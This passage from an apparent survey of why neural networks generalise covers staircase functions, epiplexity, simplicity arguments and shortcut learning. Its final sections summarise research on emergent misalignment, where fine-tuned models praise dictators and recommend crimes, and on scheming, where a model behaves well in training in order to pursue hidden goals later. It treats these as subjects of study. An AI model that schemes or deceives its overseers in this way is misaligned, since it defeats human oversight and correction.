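The last term is the parity of all ten bits. If it were the only term, a learner would have to find the right set of ten bits among about 10^10 possible sets from the 50 inputs. But the first term makes x₁ correlate with the output, so a learner can find x₁ by checking 50 single bits. Once the network has a unit that computes x₁, the learner can find the second bit by checking which of the remaining 49 correlates with the output when multiplied by x₁. Finding all ten bits this way takes at most 455 checks.

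Learning each term of a staircase function lowers the loss by itself and makes the next term easier to find. A plain parity has only the last term, so gradient descent has no easier terms to learn first. The theorem on learning staircase functions covers a training method that works through the network layer by layer and changes weights individually. In experiments, standard residual networks trained with stochastic gradient descent also learned these functions.

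This makes somewhat more precise the idea that training builds a program piece by piece, with simpler programs on the way to complex ones. It also makes the idea easier to test, because it predicts that training will fail when the early pieces do not improve the fit, even if the whole program is short. Researchers do not yet know whether photographs and text have enough staircase structure to explain why networks learn from them.

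### Supervising the intermediate steps

If a task has no natural staircase, a teacher can supply one. For the parity of ten hidden bits, each training example can include the product of the first two, then of the first three, and so on. The learner predicts each product from the input bits and the earlier products.

Each step is now a parity of only two available values. The first step has 1,225 possible pairs, and the ninth has 1,653 because the eight earlier results are added to the 50 inputs. Trying every pair at every step takes about 13,000 checks, compared with 10^10 when searching for the whole set at once. In 2022, Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved more generally that supervising intermediate steps can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable if the task breaks down into a polynomial number of simple steps.

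The final function and its Kolmogorov complexity are the same in both cases, and only the training data differ. But only a person or program that already knows the hidden positions can produce the intermediate results. The benefit therefore applies to learning a known method from worked examples. For the same reason, a language model may learn procedures from worked solutions that it could not feasibly learn from questions and final answers alone.

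### Functions made of small parts

Tomaso Poggio and colleagues have proposed that deep networks succeed because the functions they learn are compositionally sparse, meaning that they are built from parts that each depend on only a few inputs. They argue that every efficiently computable function has this property, because a computation that takes a polynomial number of steps can be unrolled into a Boolean circuit of polynomial size, in which each gate takes only one or two bits as input.

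Compositional sparsity helps explain why networks of reasonable size can represent efficiently computable functions, because a small network can copy a small Boolean circuit, but it explains poorly why training finds them. The parity of ten bits is a chain of nine two-input gates, so it is about as compositionally sparse as a function can be, yet it is hard to learn from final labels. Cryptographic functions are also efficient to compute, but they are designed to be hard to learn from examples. Since all efficiently computable functions are compositionally sparse, sparsity cannot explain why networks learn some of them and fail on others. Poggio and colleagues themselves treat learnability and optimisation as open questions. The staircase results suggest that the parts of a function need to be small and also detectable before the network has learned the rest.

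### Compared with enumerating programs

The table compares the main ways of finding ten hidden bits among 50. The counts leave out the computation needed to test each candidate. The row for Levin search is based on a program that needs 40 bits of code in addition to the name of the set.

| Method | Size of the search |
|---|---|
| Trying every set | 10^10 sets |
| Levin search for a program that names the set | about 10^22 (2^73) |
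| Staircase function | 455 single bits |
| Supervised intermediate steps | 13,000 pairs of values |
| Gaussian elimination, if the learner already has it | 125,000 operations |

Levin search could also find Gaussian elimination and run it on the examples, but if the program were 500 bits long, the search would take about 2^500 (roughly 10^150) times as long as running the program directly.

Gradient descent has an advantage over enumeration when each part of a program improves the fit on its own. Suppose a program has ten parts of 20 bits each. Enumerating complete programs means searching through 2^200 candidates, about 10^60. Finding the parts one at a time takes at most ten searches of 2^20, or about ten million candidates in total. If no part helps until all ten are present, local search may be no better than enumeration. The program-synthesis hypothesis therefore requires that real tasks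 have short programs whose parts training can find separately.

### The structure a limited learner can extract

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. It modifies minimum description length by allowing only models that run within a time limit.

The data's epiplexity is the length of the best such model. Its time-bounded entropy is the expected number of bits needed to describe the data using that model, which measures the part that looks random to such a learner. Fair coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best model is a short program that gives heads a 50% chance every time. A simple repeating pattern has little entropy and little epiplexity.

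The measure differs most from Kolmogorov complexity for pseudorandom numbers. A secure generator can stretch a secret seed of, say, 256 bits into a million bits that no feasible computation can distinguish from coin tosses. Each output has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program containing the generator and the seed produces it. But the definition averages over all seeds, so no single model can have the right seed built in. Finzi and colleagues prove, assuming secure generators exist, that for a learner limited to polynomial time the output's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length and its epiplexity is close to a constant.

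Searching directly for the best program is intractable, so the team estimates both quantities by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods measures the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 5 to 3 bits per token over a million tokens, the area is a million bits. This estimate is often several times larger than the one from the other, more rigorous method, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

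In one test, networks had to predict the result of running a cellular automaton for 48 steps on a row of 64 cells. Each cell is 0 or 1, and at each step a rule sets its new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so specifying one takes eight bits.

| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
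| 30 | Makes no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

The three rules have equally short programs and take the same time to run, but they led to completely different results. This is strong evidence that program length alone does not determine what a network learns.

The high entropy estimate for rule 30 is weaker evidence about learners with limited time in general. Simulating rule 30 for 48 steps takes only 3,072 cell updates, far less work than one pass through a typical language model. A short program can therefore predict these data perfectly within the time limit, so by the formal definition their entropy is close to zero. The estimate is high because the networks failed to find that program. In another experiment, transformers did learn to predict eight steps of rule 30, though they could not fully learn to run it backwards.

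Parity shows the same gap between the definition and the estimate. The definition limits a model's running time but not the time needed to find the model, so the parity of ten fixed bits has almost no time-bounded entropy, and its epiplexity is little more than the 33 bits needed to specify which ten are used. An estimate from a network stuck on the plateau would treat the labels as pure noise. The estimates reflect the difficulty of training, which makes them more useful for predicting what networks will learn. But because they come from the networks' own loss curves, they cannot independently explain why training found structure in one dataset and missed it in another.

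## Whether simplicity explains generalisation

Researchers have measured preferences in neural networks for low frequencies, small weights, large volumes of weight space and small Boolean circuits. They often call them all "simplicity" and say that networks generalise because they prefer simple functions. In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues objected that this explanation sounds like classical learning theory but lacks its theorems.

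### The gap in the argument

In the classical theory, simplicity means the low capacity of a class of functions, and the guarantee of a small generalisation gap does not assume that the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard the advice that follows, to use a small class or give up some fit for a smaller one, as a sound version of Occam's razor. The newer accounts reason differently:

1. Training prefers some perfect fits to others, for example those with small weights.
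2. The preferred fits are simple.
3. Simple functions generalise better, so the preference explains why networks generalise.

Theorists have proved step 1 for some models, such as linear regression. Step 2 is a choice of words. Step 3 needs a theorem about individual functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of none. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle.

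A common explanation of double descent has the same gap. A larger function class contains every function in a smaller one, so its smoothest perfect fit to the training data is at least as smooth as the smaller class's. This improves prediction only if smoother fits predict better.

The classical theorem does not favour simple functions within a class either. The class of classifiers that output "yes" when sin(αx) is positive has only one adjustable number, α, but its VC dimension is infinite, because a fast enough wave can produce any labels on a suitable set of points. A class with a low VC dimension can also consist entirely of complicated functions. For any class of yes/no image classifiers, one can pick a set of images by tossing coins and reverse every classifier's output on those images. The new classifiers generally need long descriptions, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that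 the VC dimension stays the same, because the change matches each possible set of labels with exactly one new set.

The standard guarantee for linear predictors gives no reason to prefer small weights. It depends on how far the weights may lie from some fixed centre, and any centre will do. If the centre is zero, the guarantee weakens as the largest allowed weights grow. But a class of weights within a distance of 1 from (100, 100) has as strong a guarantee as one within a distance of 1 from (0, 0).

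### What the description-length bound proves

The description-length bound gives each function its own generalisation guarantee, which is stronger the shorter the function's description in a code chosen before seeing the data. This seems to supply the missing proof that simplicity explains generalisation, but Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bound is tight only when the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in that code, which is an assumption about the problem.

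The bound works because few functions can have short descriptions. In a prefix-free code, at most 2^1,000 functions can have descriptions of 1,000 bits or fewer, and any one of them is very unlikely to fit a large sample by luck. This holds whichever functions have the short descriptions. Suppose a code fixed in advance gives a 1,000-bit description to a random table of image labels. With 50,000 examples, the bound on the gap is 0.08 for this table, the same as for a sensible rule of that length. But the table would mislabel about 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images, so the bound guarantees only that its true error is at most 98%.

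If "simple" means "short in a code fixed in advance", a theorem links the simplicity of an individual function to a small generalisation gap. No theorem guarantees that there is a function that is short in that code and also fits the data. The classical theory has the same limitation, since it guarantees a small gap for any small class but a low error only if the class contains a good function. Sterkenburg and colleagues themselves note that Wilson's version of the bound is essentially structural risk minimisation with description length as the penalty. The old and new explanations therefore differ less than Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest. Their objection is strongest against the claim that smoothness or small weights help on every problem.

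### Why short descriptions might fit real data

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to fill the gap but endorse none. The most direct is to say that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. He accepts that nobody can ultimately justify this principle, but argues that we need some such principle to explain why induction works. Sterkenburg and colleagues find so general a claim hard to believe. The success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but this evidence does not explain the success.

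Another possibility is that people make the data simple when they choose what to record, how to classify it and which cases to leave out. CIFAR-10, for example, contains only photographs that people could sort into ten familiar kinds. This explanation applies less well to text from the internet, which companies collect largely as they find it.

The remaining proposal is to look for a separate explanation in each domain. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs have special statistical properties, including correlations among many pixels and patterns that recur across scales according to a power law, and that deep networks are well suited to exploit them. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this proposal a retreat because it gives up on a general principle. It is also the easiest of the three to test. Teney and colleagues argued in 2025 that standard ReLU networks are close to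 ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tabular data, which supports explaining each domain separately.

### Any preference can count as simplicity

An older objection is that any preference can be called simple. An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable functions, so whatever a learner prefers has a short description in some language. The cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 in the opening example fitted the three observations but predicted 9 where most people would say 0. Someone who gives this function a prior probability of one half can describe it with the single bit 0 and start every other description with a 1, which makes the cubic simpler than f(x) = x in that language.

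Every learner, good or bad, prefers functions that are simple in its own language. A simplicity explanation is therefore informative only if researchers choose the measure of simplicity independently of the learner. Some experiments meet this condition. Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure from file compression, and could have found that random networks do not favour functions with low complexity.

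Simplicity measured by Kolmogorov complexity still depends on the choice of language. The language must be universal, and the complexities given by any two universal languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be larger than any dataset. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) is the standard reference for this problem. Ebtekar and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a universal prior can distribute its probability in any way over the sequences of a given length.

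A universal predictor can learn very slowly if it is built on a badly chosen universal machine. Suppose a machine runs an ordinary universal machine on the rest of its input if the input begins with a million 1s. Otherwise, it skips to just after the first 0 and copies everything that follows. This machine is universal, because a header of a million 1s lets it imitate any other machine. But the programs with that header have a combined weight of at most 2^(−1,000,000), while the copying programs give every sequence of n bits a weight of about 2^(−n). For the first 999,900 bits, the programs with the header therefore hold at most about 2^(−100) of the remaining weight. Even after 999,900 zeros in a row, the predictor gives the next bit almost exactly even odds.

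The predictor eventually learns, and the mixture bound still holds for it, with a penalty of more than a million bits. Universality alone therefore barely constrains what a learner does with a realistic amount of data. Most people would reject this machine as unnatural, but requiring the machine to have a short description would not exclude it, since a few lines of ordinary code can specify it.

### Do real data and networks share a bias?

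In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) use experiments to argue that real data have low Kolmogorov complexity in ordinary languages such as Python, and that networks prefer such data. They argue that this match explains why one kind of network works in so many domains.

They began by compressing two datasets with bzip2, a standard file compressor, and included the size of the decompression program in the results. Amazon reviews shrank to 393.2 MB, compared with 836.7 MB when they shuffled the data first. Recorded speech shrank to 8.36 GB, compared with 9.69 GB after shuffling. Text drawn uniformly at random would have a chance below 10^(−1,292,913,987) of compressing as far as the reviews did.

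A trained network can also compress labels. Its log loss on them is about the number of bits they take once the network is known, so

bits for all the labels ≤ total log loss + bits to describe the network + a small overhead

Listing the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels directly takes about 166,000 bits. Goldblum and colleagues encoded the labels using highly compressible trained networks, whose architecture and decoder took only about 20,000 bits of code. The total for the labels and network together was far below 166,000 bits. Most of the tabular datasets they tried could also be compressed this way. They balanced the classes, so a network could not save bits just by favouring a common one. With random labels, a network can almost never save more bits than its own description takes up, so these results rule out the uniformly random labels that the no-free-lunch theorems assume.

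They then trained convolutional networks, which are designed for photographs, on tabular data for problems such as predicting clicks and airline delays. Each column became one pixel of an image, so neighbouring pixels had no special relation to each other. The networks still did well, and the description-length bound nearly matched their test error on these datasets. This is good evidence that a short description can account for generalisation even where the architecture's assumptions about the data are wrong. But to keep the networks compressible, the team trained them along at most 2,000 random directions in weight space, so the result does not show that ordinary training tends to find networks with short descriptions.

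Language models show the same bias towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from small formulas made of addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, much as in Solomonoff's prior. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, had a stronger bias towards simple sequences than a much smaller one.

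GPT-3 had trained on a vast amount of human text, in which simple sequences are presumably common. To separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training, the team generated 100,000 binary sequences of length 100 from each of several sources. They measured the complexity of each of these sequences as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
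|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Base, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

The difference between coin tosses and the untrained models is much too consistent to be chance, but it is only about a third of a symbol. Nearly all the bias in this test came from training on text. This result weakens the claim that networks and data independently share a preference, at least for this architecture and this measure.

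Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether one learner with a soft preference could replace several specialised ones. They mixed the outputs of a small network, GoogLeNet, and a larger one, ViT, and penalised use of the larger network. The mixture scored 93.9% on CIFAR-10, where ViT alone scored 72.0%, and 81.1% on ImageNet, where GoogLeNet alone scored 69.8%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, with 72.0% against 75.2%. This supports Wilson's advice to combine flexibility with a soft preference, though the researchers decided which network counted as simple.

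Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute these findings, but they ask what the data are simple relative to, and why. Citing the datasets on which networks have succeeded so far relies on past experience, which cannot justify an inductive bias according to the no-free-lunch argument. There may also be a selection effect, since researchers tend to keep and share datasets that someone has managed to learn from.

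### From simplicity to accessibility

In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues proposed replacing simplicity with accessibility. Their approach resembles Hans Reichenbach's older defence of induction. As Sterkenburg explains, Reichenbach accepted that nobody could show that induction succeeds in every possible world, and tried to show that it succeeds wherever success is possible. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly compare a learner only with methods that people could obtain.

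One measure of how accessible a piece of information is is the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves it. Someone can specify the text of *Hamlet* by writing it all out, supplying a compressed file or giving a short command that downloads it. For a reader who owns a copy, the title is enough. The length therefore depends on what a person already has, which is called their information vantage point.

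One formalisation gives Solomonoff's universal machine a second input tape, q, which holds all the information already available, such as a snapshot of the web. A program can use a specialised method stored on this tape by including only the bits needed to find and run it. To use a programming language stored there, it needs only a pointer to the language's interpreter.

Now consider a rival predictor with code p, and let x be the data to predict. Three total log losses on x matter:

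- L(q) is the loss of the universal predictor with q on its tape.
- L(p, q) is the loss of the same predictor with the rival's code added to the tape.
- L(rival) is the loss of the rival itself.

The information that p adds about x is defined as L(q) − L(p, q), the number of bits that the universal predictor saves by having p. The theorem is that

L(q) − L(rival) ≤ (information that p adds about x) + constant

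where the constant depends only on the reference machine. The proof takes three steps.

1. Put only the rival's code p on the tape. A short fixed program can tell the machine to run p, with coin tosses from its own input wherever the rival needs random bits. If this program has c bits, the rival is one expert in the universal mixture with a weight of at least 2^(−c). By the mixture bound, the universal predictor loses at most c bits more than the rival.
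2. Add q to the tape. Another short fixed program can tell the machine to ignore q, so the extra material raises the loss by at most a second constant, d.
3. Together these give L(p, q) ≤ L(rival) + c + d. Rearranging, L(q) − L(rival) ≤ L(q) − L(p, q) + c + d, which is the theorem.

The ordinary mixture bound limits how far the predictor's loss can exceed a rival's, and every bit of the rival's program raises that limit. Under the new theorem, only bits that help to predict x raise it. If most of a long program is a random seed unrelated to the data, the seed has no effect on the limit. If the program contains 1,000 bits of next year's sports results and x records those results, the rival's loss can be about 1,000 bits lower than the predictor's.

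A second theorem shows that nobody can create such an advantage. Suppose a designer produces p from the tape q using r bits of new instructions and any number of coin tosses. The universal predictor already includes the procedure "design a predictor this way, then use it", with a weight of about 2^(−r). So, on average, p can add at most r bits of information about x, plus a constant. Luck makes little difference, because the chance of exceeding that limit by 20 bits is less than one in a million. To apply this to human designers, Ebtekar and colleagues assume that everything a brain does is computable.

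Their theory reduces the problem of language choice but does not remove it. On the machine that runs ordinary programs only after a million 1s, the helper programs in the proof need that header too, so the constant exceeds a million bits. Better information on the tape cannot help, because the programs that copy coin tosses never read it. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that people agree on a reference machine for which the constants are small, perhaps one that physics makes natural. This convention is sensible, and once people accept it, the choice of everyday programming language hardly matters. But it still depends on a judgement about which machines are reasonable.

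The theorem also covers only log loss, which lets an uncertain predictor hedge with probabilities near one half. If the learner must instead name each next bit and is scored by its number of errors, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which it is wrong every time, for example 1,000 errors in 1,000 bits. At least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" makes at most 500 errors on that sequence, though neither contains significant information about it.

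Finally, the guarantee is only relative to other accessible predictors. If the data are coin tosses, the universal predictor and all the others do equally badly. Ebtekar and colleagues say we cannot be sure the world has any structure. Their theorem gives a reason to use this bias even without that assurance, but it does not explain why the bias has worked so well.

### Whether networks have the bias

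The universal predictor with background information is still not computable, so it can explain the success of real networks only if they resemble it. Ebtekar and colleagues hypothesise that they do, with preliminary support. They cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that random wide networks often compute the same functions as narrow ones, but add that narrow networks are closely related to short programs, not identical to them. It is an open question whether this bias towards narrow networks extends to short programs in general, and whether practical training preserves it.

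For a network that has already trained on a large part of the internet, the relevant background information includes its training data or the weights that summarise them. A preference for what is accessible from that information is much more plausible, and it fits the large difference between trained and untrained GPT-2. But it does not explain how the network generalised in its first round of training.

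Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that this data cannot account for everything the networks learned, because a network could match all of its training sequences and still behave arbitrarily on new ones. Some of the generalisation must therefore come from a bias already present in the architecture and training method. Researchers have not yet established how closely that bias resembles a universal one.

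## When the preferred solution is not the intended one

A preference for simple functions helps only if the function the designers want is simple in the same sense. If a simpler, unintended function also fits the training examples, training will tend to find that one instead.

### Shortcuts

Suppose researchers train a network to sort photographs into water birds and land birds, and most of the water birds are over water. The network could use the shape of the bird or the background. Both predict the label, but watery texture is easier to detect than the shape of a beak. A network that relies on the background has learned a shortcut. It does well on new photographs from the same source, so the problem doesn't show up in the test error, but it fails on a duck standing in a field.

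According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025), Harshay Shah and colleagues used artificial datasets in 2020 to show that too strong a simplicity bias can make networks fail on data from a new source. It can also leave them vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes an attacker makes to an input to cause an error.

### When a better feature is worth its cost

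Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use minimum description length to predict which feature a network will rely on. For N training examples, a model's expected total cost is

(bits to describe the model) + N × (average log loss per label)

The first term is fixed, while the second grows with the data. A simple model with mediocre predictions is therefore preferred until the dataset is large enough to favour a complex model with better predictions.

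As an example with invented numbers, suppose three models label photographs of birds. The first uses the background, is right 90% of the time and takes 200 bits to describe. The second uses the bird's shape, is right 98% of the time and takes 2,000 bits. The third also uses tiny marks that show which photographer took the picture. It is right 99.5% of the time, because each photographer mostly photographed one kind of bird, but takes 20,000 bits. If each model's confidence matches its accuracy, the losses are 0.469, 0.141 and 0.045 bits per label.

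| Training examples | Background: total bits | Shape: total bits | Shape and marks: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 669 | 2,141 | 20,045 |
| 10,000 | 4,890 | 3,414 | 20,454 |
| 100,000 | 47,100 | 16,144 | 24,541 |
| 1,000,000 | 469,200 | 143,440 | 65,410 |

The preferred solution switches from background to shape when the saving on the labels outweighs the longer description, which happens at (2,000 − 200)/(0.469 − 0.141), or about 5,500 examples. If the background were right 97% of the time, the switch would take about 34,000 examples. If it were always right, the switch would never happen, and the designers would have to change the kind of data instead of collecting more.

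At about 187,000 examples, the photographers' marks also improve prediction enough to justify a more complex model. This third model is the best predictor for this collection, but it may fail on pictures by other photographers. More data removes one unreliable feature and later brings in another. Between the two switch points, the network uses neither, because there is too little data to justify using the marks.

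Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where the network had to tell whether a digit was below or above 5. Each image also had a colour that was loosely related to the label, and a pattern of pixels along its right edge that a network could use only by memorising many such patterns. To estimate the description length of a model that uses one feature, the team trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only that feature predicted the label. They then added up how much the loss on each new batch exceeded the final model's loss. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

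They then trained ordinary networks on datasets of many sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy. The dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976. Networks switched at smaller datasets when the colour was made less reliable, and at larger ones when more edge patterns were added. But they switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts that they switch all at once.

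The match is impressive, but the measure of simplicity comes from the networks' own learning curves. Once researchers know how quickly a network learns each of two features alone, the theory can predict how the two will compete, but it does not explain why networks learn colour faster than shape.

### A stronger bias can help or hurt

Chang and colleagues varied the strength of the bias in CLIP models, which match images with text. They made the activation functions smoother in some models and rescaled the layer normalisation in others. They measured simplicity by dividing the output's sensitivity to broad, low-frequency changes in an image by its sensitivity to fine, high-frequency ones. In one model, smoothing raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42.

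After fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), models with a stronger bias tended to be more accurate on images from a new source. They were also more robust to attacks designed for a different network, but models with a weaker bias were more robust to attacks designed for them.

The result on new sources and Shah's demonstration may involve different shortcuts, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. Smoothing makes a network less sensitive to fine detail, so it should help if the unreliable feature is a fine texture but not if it is a large area of blue.

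### Training away from an exact solution

Ordinary training can also move a network away from the intended solution when that solution is the simple one. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started with correct networks and tested whether further training kept them correct. They used six formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a strict rule, such as some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. For each language they had a small recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries information forward. Its predictions matched the true probabilities of the next symbol.

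A network that outputs the true probabilities does not have the lowest possible training loss. The frequencies in a random sample always differ a little from the true probabilities, and a network can lower its loss by fitting those differences. A regulariser is supposed to prevent this. The team compared an objective that counts the bits needed to write the network down with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1), a penalty on their squares (L2, the usual form of weight decay) and no penalty. The bit-counting objective encodes each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 (1/10) takes fewer bits than the smaller weight 0.02234 (1,117/50,000).

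The table shows how far the final test loss was above the best possible value when the search could change only the weights. The networks in the last column had no penalty but had a limit on their total description length.

| Task | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets, one kind | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Nested brackets, two kinds | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% | 19.5% |
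| Addition formulas | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 21.3% |
| A fragment of English | 0.8% | 12.7% | 39.3% | 38.4% |

On the two remaining languages, which need only counting, every method stayed within 0.2%.

These results help explain why Musat's theorem about small weights and short programs requires weights of limited precision. An ordinary weight can be tiny and still store a lot of information in its digits, and penalising its size doesn't prevent that.

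However, the networks in the table came from a genetic search, which makes random changes and keeps the networks that score best. The number of bits in a description changes in jumps, so it has no gradient. With gradient descent, the team could test only the other three objectives, on the three simplest languages. All three objectives moved the networks away from the exact solution, by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points without a penalty and by up to 4.2 points with one. The team tried only one strength for each penalty, so a weaker one might move the networks less. Abudy and colleagues say that description length works with any optimisation algorithm, but they have not shown this for gradient descent. The experiments also test whether an objective keeps an exact solution, which is easier than finding one.

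### From narrow training to broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on one kind of bad behaviour can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the original 2025 experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of answers to 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

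A model trained on examples of insecure code could fit them by writing insecure code and changing nothing else, or by behaving badly in general. Both solutions can achieve the same training loss because the examples contain only code, so the model's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

The compression account suggests why training might favour the broad solution. A language model has already learned from human text how reckless and malicious people write, so a small change may be enough to bring out that behaviour. Limiting it to code would take extra bits. If the training data contain only insecure code, the limit doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to encode the labels, so no amount of such data would offset the extra bits. This reasoning assumes that the limit takes extra bits in the model's own terms, which only experiments can show.

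Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that Soligo and colleagues found the broad solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, using measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and Weckauff's team looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. They checked whether any run behaved clearly better than another despite having a lower training loss. The differences were small, and shrank as the team evaluated more answers. This agrees with Soligo's result, but changing the schedule is a weak way to search for a different solution, and the team accepts that all its runs may have ended in the same minimum.

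Nadaf looked for the source of the broad behaviour in a 14-billion-weight model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Nadaf then compared the model's internal activity in the two cases. The differences lay along similar directions across four unrelated topics, with an overlap 657 times as large as expected by chance.

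Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of answers. Fine-tuning therefore seems to reuse something the model already has. But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment does not separate the narrow solution from the broad one. The experiment also covers only one model.

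Nadaf did not find the flat direction in the loss that a simple volume argument would suggest if the broad solution is more stable. In the part of weight space where three misaligned models had concentrated their changes, the loss curved in the ordinary way, and its total curvature was about seven times that in a random part of the same size. This counts against the simplest explanation by flatness, but Nadaf measured the curvature around the original model, which does not tell us how much volume surrounds the broad and narrow solutions that fine-tuning might reach.

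Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the broad misbehaviour in the same 14-billion-weight model but doubt that it is robust. They fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore good behaviour, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers in the dataset were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

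Answer length is the sort of simple feature that shortcuts rely on. The broad shift after the first fine-tuning does occur, but how quickly it reverses and whether it returns can depend on features of the data unrelated to whether the advice is good or bad.

### The dispute over scheming

The fine-tuned models misbehave openly, but some researchers also worry about scheming, or deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. A capable schemer would fit the training examples as well as a model with the intended goals, so whether training would produce one is also a question about inductive bias.

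Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, analysed the question in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He said that researchers do not understand the inductive biases of machine learning well, so he considered high and low path dependence separately. If path dependence is high, the outcome depends on the order in which a model acquires its abilities and goals. If it is low, every training run produces a similar model, and general biases, such as those towards simplicity and speed, determine what that model is like. A summary, *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, says that deceptive models are simpler than genuinely aligned ones but slower. It calls his claims somewhat speculative.

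According to the simplicity argument, a model that behaves well because it shares its designers' goal must contain a detailed specification of that goal. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, because behaving well in training would serve nearly all of them.

Joe Carlsmith discusses counting arguments in his report *Scheming AIs*. In the strict version, many more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behaviour, so we should expect training to produce a schemer. He puts more trust in a hazier version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless something about training prevents it.

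Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks always overfit. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the examples. Almost all of these functions are wrong on nearly every other pair, yet the network generalised.

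This defeats any argument that counts every function or goal equally. In the discussion of the post, Hubinger replied that the argument should count weight settings instead, since a simple function is produced by more of them. Counting this way gives the prior over functions behind the volume hypothesis. That prior predicts that networks generalise, but it could still favour schemers.

### Counting with the right weights

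Once simpler solutions get more weight, the counting and simplicity arguments become the same argument. As a toy model, let strings of a fixed length stand for networks, with any bits that a program does not use left free. Suppose it takes g bits to specify the intended goal. A schemer needs no particular goal, so the free bits can supply one, but it needs s extra bits of machinery to work out what training rewards and when to stop cooperating. Then

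(number of schemers) / (number of models with the intended goal) = 2^(g − s)

If the intended goal takes g = 40 bits to describe and the machinery for deception takes s = 25, there are about 33,000 schemers for every model with the intended goal. If s is 45 instead, models with the intended goal are 32 times as common as schemers. The argument for scheming therefore depends on a bias towards short descriptions and on the intended goal taking more bits than the machinery for deception.

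The intended goal may take little extra information to specify. A capable model already has to represent what its designers want in order to predict what they will reward, so it could adopt that goal with a short pointer to the existing representation. A schemer, which behaves well in training to advance a different goal, needs the same representation, so having a simpler goal gives it less of an advantage than the simplicity argument for scheming implies. It also has to do extra reasoning before it answers, which uses some of the limited number of steps in a network of fixed depth.

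Belrose and Pope reject the set-up because it assumes that a model stores its goal in a separate place. If they are right, there is no g to compare with s. They think a "goal" is only a convenient description of many learned habits, and that training for one task does not push a network to keep its goal separate from the rest.

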